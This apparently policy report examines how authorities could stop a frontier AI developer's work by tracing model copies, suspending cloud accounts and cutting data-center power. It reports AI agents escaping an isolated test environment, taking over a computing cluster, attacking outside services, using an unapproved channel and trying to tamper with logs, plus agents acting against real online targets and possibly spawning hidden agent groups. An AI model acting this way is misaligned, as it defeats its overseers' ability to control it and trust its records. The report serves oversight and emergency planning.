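Some employees may be able to train their own variants of a model, and Stix and colleagues warn that these can be difficult to track. A variant's project name may not show which model it came from, and a colleague may have built another tool on the variant. A search for files of the right size would find many full copies but could miss a variant stored as a small set of changes to the original weights. Nobody can run such a variant without the original weights.

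Models trained on the named model's outputs are a harder problem because they contain none of its weights. Outsiders use this technique, called distillation, to imitate a competitor's model. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model improves markedly at high-risk tasks such as hacking. A developer has far more transcripts than that. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 in one review of its cybersecurity evaluations alone.

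The July FRONTIER text would extend an order to models trained on the model named in the order, but it is unclear which models that includes. If the named model wrote most of the training code for its successor and scored the successor's practice attempts, officials could argue that the order covers the successor too. An order that broad could halt most of the company's research. A narrower rule could cover only models trained directly on a large number of the named model's outputs, and the developer's data records should show which models those are.

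Agents may also have rented servers, opened accounts or scheduled tasks outside the company, and these could remain active after the model is stopped. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets online. One agent opened accounts on an outside service. After a stop, staff would have to trace such accounts through payment records and outgoing network traffic, then ask each provider to close them.

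Outsiders would have little chance of noticing if a developer kept using a copy of the model. Four servers can run a trillion-weight model on about 45 kilowatts, roughly 0.01% of the power at the 400-megawatt site in the earlier example.

### How far to trust the company's own controls

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents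 from one another, so any official who relied on its description of the system during the attack would have been misinformed.

The incident casts more doubt on a developer's lists and logs than on its ability to switch a model off. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the published summary does not describe them resisting a shutdown. Unless they had obtained the weights or access to another model, they would still have needed OpenAI's servers to keep answering their requests. But they tried to tamper with logs, so officials should compare the company's account with records its agents have no permission to change, such as a cloud provider's bills.

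In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small groups of agents running without human knowledge, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. METR expected such groups to become substantially more robust in the following months. A stop that would have worked in March may therefore need stronger controls now.

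Developers can also make ordinary mistakes when searching their own records. Anthropic used AI agents to search the 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic later said the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. During a stop, a company should check its inventory by a second method and should not use the suspended model to compile it.

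Outside investigators also need time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on events from July 7 to 13 rather than the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which matters most for a stop. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A provisional order under the July FRONTIER text could expire before the investigation was finished.

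Officials planning a stop would need to know which of a developer's internal systems each model could reach. The developer could record this in advance, preferably in a map of each model's permissions that it keeps up to date. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic on which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, and complained that the company had not fully answered.

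### A full stop or limits on particular uses

A full stop could weaken the developer's security if the suspended model reviews code or monitors other agents, because those checks would end while staff are making hurried changes to important systems. Engineers should stop the agents first and the monitoring last. An order naming only Anthropic's newest model would let Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 keep monitoring internal use, but an order covering all of Anthropic's models would stop them too. A developer could prepare by keeping an older model, or simpler software, ready to take over each security task.

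Stopping internal use would also disrupt ordinary work. One Anthropic employee said they had not personally written any code for about five months. If the median estimate in the March poll were right, losing all AI would cut research output by three quarters. Losing only the newest model would reduce output much less, because staff could return to the previous one. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

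The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a more selective approach in August 2026. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Under IFP's proposal, experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or making models and society safer. IFP argues that this could reduce the danger without slowing innovation overall.

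The proposal relies on incentives and leaves the thresholds for later, so it could help manage a trend but would be too slow for an emergency. It also depends on separating risky research from other work, which is hard to do when the same coding agent may fix a security flaw and speed up the training code on the same day. A cap on computing power would not reliably separate them either. The April safety experiment on supervising stronger models used about $18,000 of computing, which buys roughly a week on four eight-chip servers at the rental price used earlier, and a project to make models more capable could be just as small.

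Limits on permissions are easier to enforce. Administrators can stop agents from changing training code or submitting jobs to research clusters and still let them read code and report flaws. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which selected staff such as security researchers have full use of a model and others have limited use or none. They also want developers and governments to agree on "disaster resilience plans" that specify who can act in an emergency and where. An emergency tier, with a short list of people and programs that keep access, would fit easily into such a plan.

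Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can sustain partial stops for weeks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains models) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only after repairs, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the summer's incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, much as IFP proposes. But Anthropic chose what to pause and when to resume, and a company under orders would have more reason to interpret the limits loosely.

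In an emergency, it would be safest to block all requests to the model and then allow a few named security programs to use it again. Officials can check a list of ten permitted programs much more easily than they can judge whether thousands of employees are avoiding a forbidden kind of research. The permitted programs should have no permission to start training jobs or launch other agents, and someone outside the research teams should approve each addition to the list.

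## Suspending a developer's workloads through cloud providers

If a developer rents its machines, the company that runs them can switch them off without the developer's help. In late 2026, officials could use this method against OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power. It would be much less effective against Meta, and would have very little effect on Google or SpaceX's AI division, which train mainly in their own data centers.

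### Who runs the machines

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the publicly known contracts for AI computing power, though some of the values are upper limits. OpenAI's largest suppliers on that list are Oracle, at about $300 billion, and Microsoft, at $250 billion. OpenAI keeps adding suppliers. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), and in November it signed up TensorWave, a smaller provider, for 457 megawatts (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

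Anthropic also owns little of its infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May, SpaceX. In August it added Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*).

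The table lists large sites whose owners and users Epoch AI has identified, plus other known suppliers. Developers rarely disclose which models they train at which sites, but SpaceX said in its prospectus in May that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Developer | Large sites and their owners | Other capacity | Could an outside provider stop its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
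| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene (Oracle); Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Amazon, TensorWave and others | Yes, most of it |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle (Amazon); Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Google, Microsoft, Volta; leased sites of its own to come | Yes, most of it |
| Meta | Prometheus (Meta) | Rents from CoreWeave, Google and others | Only the rented part |
| Google | Its own data centers | Little known | No, for the main sites |
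| SpaceX's AI division | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Little known | No, for the main sites |

This map is incomplete. By September 2026, the data set described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power, up from 15% at launch.

Several companies may also share control of one site. The industry directory Baxtel lists the building at Frontier 1, a Stargate site under construction in Texas, as leased from Vantage Data Centers. Oracle and OpenAI are planning the site together. In such cases the landlord typically controls physical access and the power supply, the cloud company controls the servers, and the developer controls the jobs. A landlord ordered to suspend the developer's account would be unable to do so.

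Anthropic is moving toward a similar arrangement. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them. If those partners provide only buildings and hardware, they may have no cloud account to suspend and would have to switch off the servers instead.

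### Providers as intermediaries

The idea of giving cloud providers a formal role in AI regulation comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares providers to banks, which must check who their customers are, and to airlines, which must refuse to board certain passengers. Providers would secure the models they host, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what developers report, and restrict access for those who break the rules. Few companies can supply a frontier cluster, so a regulator would have to deal with only a few providers.

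Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware and already do this routinely. They also think providers could probably tell large-scale pretraining from inference and estimate the number of operations using data they mostly already collect. But they judge that a provider cannot cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

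Those judgments date from 2024, and the paper assumes that training a large model requires chips in one place. Developers have since spread runs over several sites and shifted toward reinforcement learning, so a provider today might see only part of a run and mistake it for a model serving customers. Heim and colleagues did anticipate that developers might split work among providers, and they recommended standard reports that a regulator could combine.

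### Rules on knowing the customer

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers working at frontier scale. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025.

Later rules have approached the problem through chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies applying to export certain advanced chips must show that the recipient will screen its remote users. Applicants must also list any remote users that are based in China, Russia or six other places, or are owned by companies based there.

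The rule of November 19, 2026 goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said it was meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS (2026)). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

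The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and they would draw about one megawatt. The rule also adds together the performance of data centers that are networked to work as one, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

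None of this lets officials suspend an American developer's workloads. Even where the rule applies, data centers already serving the foreign customers it covers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. But providers that comply will have to trace who owns their customers and add up each customer's use across sites, and they would need the same records to carry out a stop order quickly.

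### Cutting off an account step by step

A large developer may have hundreds of accounts with one provider. The provider's staff would first list them from billing records, then block them from starting new machines so the run could not restart automatically.

Next, staff would revoke the credentials that people and programs use to send commands to the cloud. Machines already running would continue training, and an engineer connected directly to one of them might remain logged in. Some temporary credentials remain valid for hours unless the provider cancels them separately.

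The provider should freeze storage, leaving the files in place, before it stops the machines. Suspending an account is safer than closing it, because Amazon, for example, can permanently delete the contents of a closed account after 90 days.

The provider's staff can then end the virtual machines, which are software-defined computers running on the provider's servers. In training, one virtual machine usually fills a whole server. Ending it often erases the server's internal drives, including any checkpoint stored only there. The provider cannot save the run's state, because the developer's software does that, but it can first send a shutdown signal and give that software a few minutes to save a final checkpoint.

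If the developer rents a dedicated cluster, the provider also disconnects it from the network and keeps it out of service. It would probably shut the servers down in batches to avoid a sudden drop in power demand. The commands should take minutes, and a provider that has rehearsed could plausibly finish the shutdown within an hour. Finding the right accounts and getting lawyers to approve the shutdown could easily take longer.

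These steps stop everything in the accounts, which may include public products, internal tools and security monitoring as well as training. To keep some of these workloads running, the provider would need the developer to identify the cluster running the model named in the order. Amazon could withdraw Fable 5 by name in June only because it resells Anthropic's models to its own customers. It has no model names for the jobs that Anthropic runs on rented servers.

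### When the customer controls more of the system

Some developers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they install and control all the software. The provider then has no virtual machine to shut down and may be unable to log in. It can still disable the server's network port or turn the server off, usually through a small built-in management computer that works independently of the main processors.

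Customers can also hold their own encryption keys. The provider can then still shut down machines and block access to files, but it cannot read a checkpoint or confirm which model it contains. The developer can also destroy the key, which would make the stored copies unusable. An order to the provider should therefore come with an order to the developer to preserve its keys.

A developer's technicians may work in the data center, where they could restart servers, reconnect cables or carry out drives after the provider suspended the account. The provider would have to cancel their badges and logins at the same time, and officials might have to enter the building if the technicians refused to leave.

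### How fast providers have acted before

In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had just published US diplomatic cables, about a day after a senator's staff contacted the company. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason. WikiLeaks was back online from European servers within hours.

Amazon gave the social network Parler slightly more notice in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. It sent a letter on a Saturday and suspended the account late on Sunday, but preserved Parler's data. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler took about five weeks to return through another host.

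Sanctions had a similar result in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

A slower case that year is more worrying for a stop order. On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated through its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and disabled some of the unit's services on September 25. By then the unit had reportedly moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands. That is more data than the 360 full checkpoints of a trillion-weight model in the earlier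 example.

In all four cases, a provider withdrew service for legal or policy reasons within hours or days of deciding to. But the customers were websites, an oil company and an intelligence archive, and none was training a frontier model. A provider would probably hesitate longer before suspending one of its largest customers, especially if it had invested in that customer.

### Conflicts of interest and contracts

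Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, buy its models and compete with it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each can waive its cap. These investors could lose a lot of money in a long stop and might interpret an order narrowly. SpaceX has different incentives because it could use any capacity Anthropic vacated to train Grok.

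A rival might also shut down more than the order required, or be slow to restore service. Officials could reduce both risks by naming the accounts and clusters in the order, setting a deadline for restoring them, and comparing the provider's usage records with the developer's.

A suspension could also lead to contract disputes. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the life of its agreements. Anthropic must pay these minimums even if it uses less, but the money falls due only as the providers deliver the capacity. If a provider were forbidden to let Anthropic use its machines, the two sides could disagree about whether the provider had delivered them. Anthropic can end these agreements if a provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, so it might also argue that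 the suspension was such a breach.

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the rented capacity is available, so a 45-day provisional order would then affect about $4.6 billion in fees. Ending the contract would take too long to serve as an emergency stop. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that neither company can give notice before January 2027, and service would continue for 90 days after notice.

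Congress could remove one of the provider's main reasons to delay by including protection from damages in a stop-order law. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that obey orders under that law, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The stop-order law should also specify who pays for the idle machines, since immunity from damages would not necessarily decide whether the developer still owes rent.

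Suspending a developer's account affects only the machines assigned to that account, even at a shared site such as Colossus 2. Disconnecting a whole building or shutting down a shared storage system would also affect the provider's other customers, so providers should take these steps only if account controls fail.

### Moving the work to another provider

A developer that lost one provider could try to resume training at another. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Moving a large run midway is harder than placing new jobs, because the developer needs a recent checkpoint, tens of thousands of available chips and training code that works well on them. Even the owner of a cluster can struggle to combine it with others. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX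 rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it couldn't make the data* that SpaceX rented out the site after delays and mismatched chips hampered its efforts to link it to its other data centers.

A developer with large contracts at several cloud providers would still have chips at the others if one provider suspended its workloads. It could reassign those chips from serving customers or running experiments, and the training run might resume within hours if the developer had already stored a checkpoint with one of them.

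Officials would therefore have to send orders to all the developer's providers at once. For Anthropic, this means at least Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Volta, and the partners that provide any leased sites already operating. Each provider should freeze storage at the same agreed minute, then begin shutting down machines. Officials could also issue a notice forbidding other cloud companies to take on the suspended work, much as sanctions lists bar banks from serving named customers.

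To suspend a developer's workloads, a government needs an up-to-date list of the developer's cloud providers and accounts. Anthropic's stock-market filing names its largest suppliers, but OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and new contracts can appear within weeks. A law could require each developer to file a confidential list with the regulator and update it before using a new provider.

A US order might not bind a foreign provider with no American business. Officials would then need help from that provider's government, or they could threaten to restrict the provider's future supply of American chips, as the November rule does for data centers serving Chinese companies.

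## Cutting electricity to AI data centers

A utility can disconnect a data center without passwords, a list of accounts, or help from the developer or the cloud company. Several governments have had utilities disconnect cryptocurrency miners. But many large data centers can run for a while without the grid, and some have their own power plants. Colossus 2, the largest AI site in operation, received no utility power in May 2026, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

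### From the power line to the chip

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts usually connects to the transmission network, the high-voltage part of the grid. The line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, then divides the power among the data halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the switchgear and the server racks takes over if the incoming power fails.

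The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, describes three kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some data centers have central battery units of two to five megawatts, and others put a small battery in each rack. In the third design, a flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. The batteries only need to last until the backup generators are running.

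An operator in the utility's control room can open the substation's breakers remotely within seconds. That operator takes instructions from the utility's managers and from the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities. The data center owns most of the equipment beyond the substation, and normally only its own technicians can switch it.

| Where someone cuts the power | Who can do it | Whose instructions they follow | What keeps running |
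|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | Utility control room | Utility managers or the grid operator | Everything that has batteries and generators behind it |
| Main switchgear | Data center technicians | The site's owner or the cloud company | The same, unless technicians also stop the generators from starting |
| Backup generators | Data center technicians | The site's owner or the cloud company | Anything on grid power; otherwise the servers, for minutes, on batteries |
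| On-site gas turbines | Power plant staff, or the gas supplier at its valve | The plant's owner or the pipeline company | Anything on grid power or batteries |
| Circuits to individual racks | Data center technicians | The cloud company or the developer | Every other rack |

Technicians can switch off one developer's racks without cutting power to the rest of the building, but they need to be told which racks those are. At the substation, the utility can only cut power to whole buildings or large sections of the site.

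Backup generators start automatically when grid power fails. If officials want the servers to lose power, the site's technicians have to disable the generators before the utility opens its breakers.

### How long a one-gigawatt site could keep going

Suppose a utility disconnects a site that draws one gigawatt, including cooling. Data centers commonly install enough batteries to run at full load for about five minutes, which would take about 83 megawatt-hours at this site.

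Diesel generators would normally take over in less than a minute. A site this large would need more than 330 of them at three megawatts each. They burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 70,000 gallons an hour for the whole site. Operators often store enough fuel for one or two days, which here would be 1.7 to 3.4 million gallons. To keep running after that, the site would need about eight tanker trucks an hour, and officials could order the fuel suppliers to stop delivering.

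A gas plant fed by a pipeline has no such limit. Simple gas turbines use more than 200 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce a gigawatt. They can run until the plant's staff shut them down or the gas supplier closes a valve.

These durations assume that the whole site keeps running. If the operator switched off the training chips and kept only 5% of the load, two days of diesel would last 40 days. With a small generator, the fuel the whole site burns in one hour could run a trillion-weight model on four servers for more than two years. Cutting grid power is therefore a poor way to end internal use of a finished model if the company is determined to continue.

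A training site may have much less backup than this, because a run that loses power can resume from a checkpoint only minutes old. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generation or UPS systems for its AI chips because the grid supply there is reliable enough. Opening the substation's breakers should stop those chips immediately.

### The two Colossus sites

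Colossus 1 in Memphis, which SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) built first, has several power sources. Cleanview estimates from satellite images and a utility document that in May 2026 the site had 300 megawatts of grid power, 12 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 198 megawatts, and 119 Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries) that could deliver about 120 megawatts.

If the utility disconnected Colossus 1, the turbines and batteries could still supply almost 320 megawatts. A Megapack holds a little under four megawatt-hours, so full batteries would last nearly four hours at that rate. After that, the turbines alone could supply about 40% of the site's normal capacity for as long as the gas kept flowing. Some turbines shut down when they lose the grid because they rely on it to keep their timing. Those at Colossus 1 can probably run without the grid, since the company started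 the site on gas generators before its full grid supply was ready.

Colossus 2 is much larger. Its servers are in Memphis, but its power comes from a plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Cleanview counted about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* explains that the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant there after opposition to turbines in Memphis. Tennessee officials could therefore act against only the servers and Mississippi officials against only the turbines, but a federal order could cover both.

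In May, Colossus 2 had no grid connection for the Memphis utility to cut, though the utility was studying one. Officials would have to order the power plant's staff to shut it down or its gas supplier to cut off the gas. Opening the breakers on the lines between Southaven and Memphis would be simpler than shutting down 59 turbines, but batteries at the data center might keep some machines running for a time. The small domestic gas line that Cleanview describes as the facility's only supply may be the only one serving the Memphis buildings, but it is almost certainly not the only one serving the power plant, because generating a gigawatt requires so much gas.

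An ordinary pollution lawsuit is far too slow for an emergency stop. On May 6, 2026, the NAACP and environmental organizations asked a federal judge to halt the plant's turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The two sides were still arguing over the request in mid-July (MLex, *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi*, 2026). On October 30, the judge rejected xAI's attempt to have the whole lawsuit dismissed (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

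The number of turbines also changed while the case was under way. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 when they sued in April. The state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Officials intending to shut the plant down would need a current list of turbines from its operator.

### When cutting the grid is enough

Developers are planning many more sites with their own power. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 59 US data centers that would generate their own electricity. Their announced capacity totals about 90 gigawatts, more than 25% of all planned US data center capacity. These figures cover data centers of every kind, and some of the projects will probably never be built.

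In early 2026, BloombergNEF found only two gigawatts of on-site gas generation running at data centers worldwide, against about 114 gigawatts planned (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). By May, the two Colossus sites alone had about 1.5 gigawatts. Most data centers therefore still depend on the grid, but the exceptions include one of the sites that officials would be most likely to target.

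| Power supply | Does cutting the grid stop training? | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only, with no backup for the chips (Fairwater Atlanta) | Yes, immediately | Nobody |
| Grid, with batteries but no generators for the chips | Yes, within minutes | Nobody |
| Grid, with full diesel backup | Only after a day or two | The site's operator, or its fuel suppliers |
| Grid and gas turbines (Colossus 1) | Partly | The plant's operator or the gas supplier |
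| Gas turbines only (Colossus 2, May 2026) | No | The plant's operator or the gas supplier |

A gas supplier can stop a plant without its owner's cooperation by shutting off its gas, much as a utility can cut off grid power. But turbines that can also burn diesel might keep running on stored fuel. A pipeline company may also serve other customers through the same valve, so it would need to know which valve supplies only the plant.

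### What grid rules already allow

Texas has the most explicit law. *S.B. No. 6*, signed in June 2025, requires utilities to be able to curtail large customers during "firm load shed", the forced cuts that grid operators use to prevent a wider blackout. The rule covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The utility must have a protocol and any necessary equipment in place before the customer connects.

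The law gives a separate power to ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. This power covers new or expanded sites above a threshold, normally 75 megawatts, whose backup generators can supply at least half their demand. In a shortage, after using nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, ERCOT can have the utility tell these sites either to start their generators or to reduce their load. A data center that chose to run its generators could keep training, so this power would often fail to stop a run. Utility Dive describes a third, voluntary program in which large customers reduce their demand when asked. The law requires at least 24 hours' notice for these requests.

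Texas regulators are still working out the details. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer* contains a rule on data centers next to existing power plants. On July 24, 2026, in the first case under that part of the law, the commission decided that an emergency cut can exceed the capacity of the plant beside the data center, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. In March, the commission also published draft connection standards for customers of 75 megawatts or more, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

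All these powers depend on a shortage of electricity or an emergency on the grid. Texas could not readily use them to stop a dangerous model while the grid was working normally. But the equipment for cutting off a new data center would work just as well for a stop order, so a new law would only need to authorize that use.

Federal and regional rules are less developed. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to offer data centers beside power plants new kinds of service, some of which PJM can interrupt when the grid is under strain. In July 2026 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to submit by December 31 its first enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads. PJM notes that NERC's standards did not previously apply to such loads.

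*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that NERC's draft rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Officials could use the register to find whom to call at each large site. The threshold proposed in May was 20 megawatts, which would have covered a training run split among four 30-megawatt sites, as in the earlier example. The later draft would not cover those sites.

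NERC has also asked utilities to act before the standards are in place. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert it issued on May 4, lists seven "essential actions". Planners should find out how fast each site can reduce its load, what on-site generation it has, and whether the site is used for AI training, inference or something else. Grid operators should set up direct communications with the sites and issue instructions to prevent emergencies. The alert is not binding and its purpose is reliability, but the same records and communication links would be useful to anyone who had to disconnect a data center for another reason.

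US Energy Department emergency orders are poorly suited to stopping a training run. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity in an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used it to let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators. Ordering power withheld from a customer because of what its computers are doing would stretch Section 202(c), which is about supplying electricity.

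Another section of the Act, 215A, might apply, but only if the AI system were attacking the grid. If the President declares an emergency over a cyberattack on the grid, the Energy Secretary can order grid owners, operators and users to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles per second. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, protective equipment can disconnect power plants or other customers and spread the disturbance.

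An accident on July 10, 2024 disconnected data centers from the grid in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. A device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed, and automatic equipment tried repeatedly to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many nearby data centers had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone manually switched it back.

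Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that about 1,500 megawatts of load, spread over some 60 data centers, dropped off the grid. NERC found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of it and that about 1,260 megawatts did not return for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, which was not high enough to cause concern. Voltage rose to as much as 7% above nominal, and operators had to bring it down.

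A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a line failed in the same region. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts of load switched too. The total was about 3,800 megawatts (the preliminary figures do not quite add up), which made this the largest such event in PJM's history. Frequency reached 60.092 cycles per second. PJM told power plants to reduce their output and was back within its limits in nine minutes.

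The grid therefore survived losing almost four gigawatts without warning. PJM was serving about 100 gigawatts that July morning, so disconnecting a one-gigawatt site would have removed about 1% of its load. PJM could probably manage that, especially if the utility gave it notice first.

Abruptly cutting power to one large data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, could cause others there to disconnect, which is more worrying than the loss of the first site. The county's data centers can together draw over 4,200 megawatts. An order against every site a developer uses could also remove several gigawatts of demand from one region at once. Texas has less margin because its grid is smaller and only weakly connected to its neighbors. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has estimated that it could safely lose only about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once.

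NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that large loads can drop within seconds, leaving operators "little or no room" to respond. Officials can avoid much of this danger by giving the grid operator a few minutes' notice and reducing the load in stages. A one-gigawatt site takes 20 minutes to shut down at 50 megawatts a minute, and PJM can reduce generation at the same pace.

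If the developer cooperates, an engineer can end the training job before the power reduction begins. If nobody at the site will help, the utility can still disconnect the site one section at a time. With ten sections and two minutes between cuts, the last section would lose power 18 minutes after the first. An instant cut would save at most those 18 minutes, so it makes sense only if they matter a great deal and the site has no backup power.

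Colossus 2 was a special case in May, when it had no utility connection. An abrupt stop there would not have disturbed the public grid, but it could have damaged the company's own equipment, because the turbines would have lost most of their load at once and had to shut down quickly to avoid overspeeding.

### Damage, other users and restoration

Modern AI racks can each draw more than 100 kilowatts, and liquid carries away most of the heat. If the pumps stop while the chips are still running on batteries, the chips heat up quickly and shut down automatically. A complete blackout is less likely to overheat them, because they stop producing heat when the pumps stop. In a planned shutdown, technicians should switch off the chips first and leave the pumps and fans running for a while. In cold weather, they may also have to keep outdoor pipes from freezing.

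Most of the hardware should survive a sudden cut, but some parts will fail when the power returns. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 chips. If one in a thousand failed to restart, its operator would have to replace about 550. The cut could also damage files that were being saved.

A stop order should normally keep power on for storage, security cameras, door locks and the systems that record network traffic. These use little electricity compared with the chips. If their power is cut too, investigators lose the records that could show whether anyone copied the weights during the shutdown.

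Electricity from a data center can also endanger utility crews. In the 2026 event, one data center fed electricity back into the broken line three times, according to preliminary findings that Dominion, the local utility, presented alongside Wharton's slides. A line can still be live after the utility has opened its end, so if a site has generators, crews have to check the other end as well.

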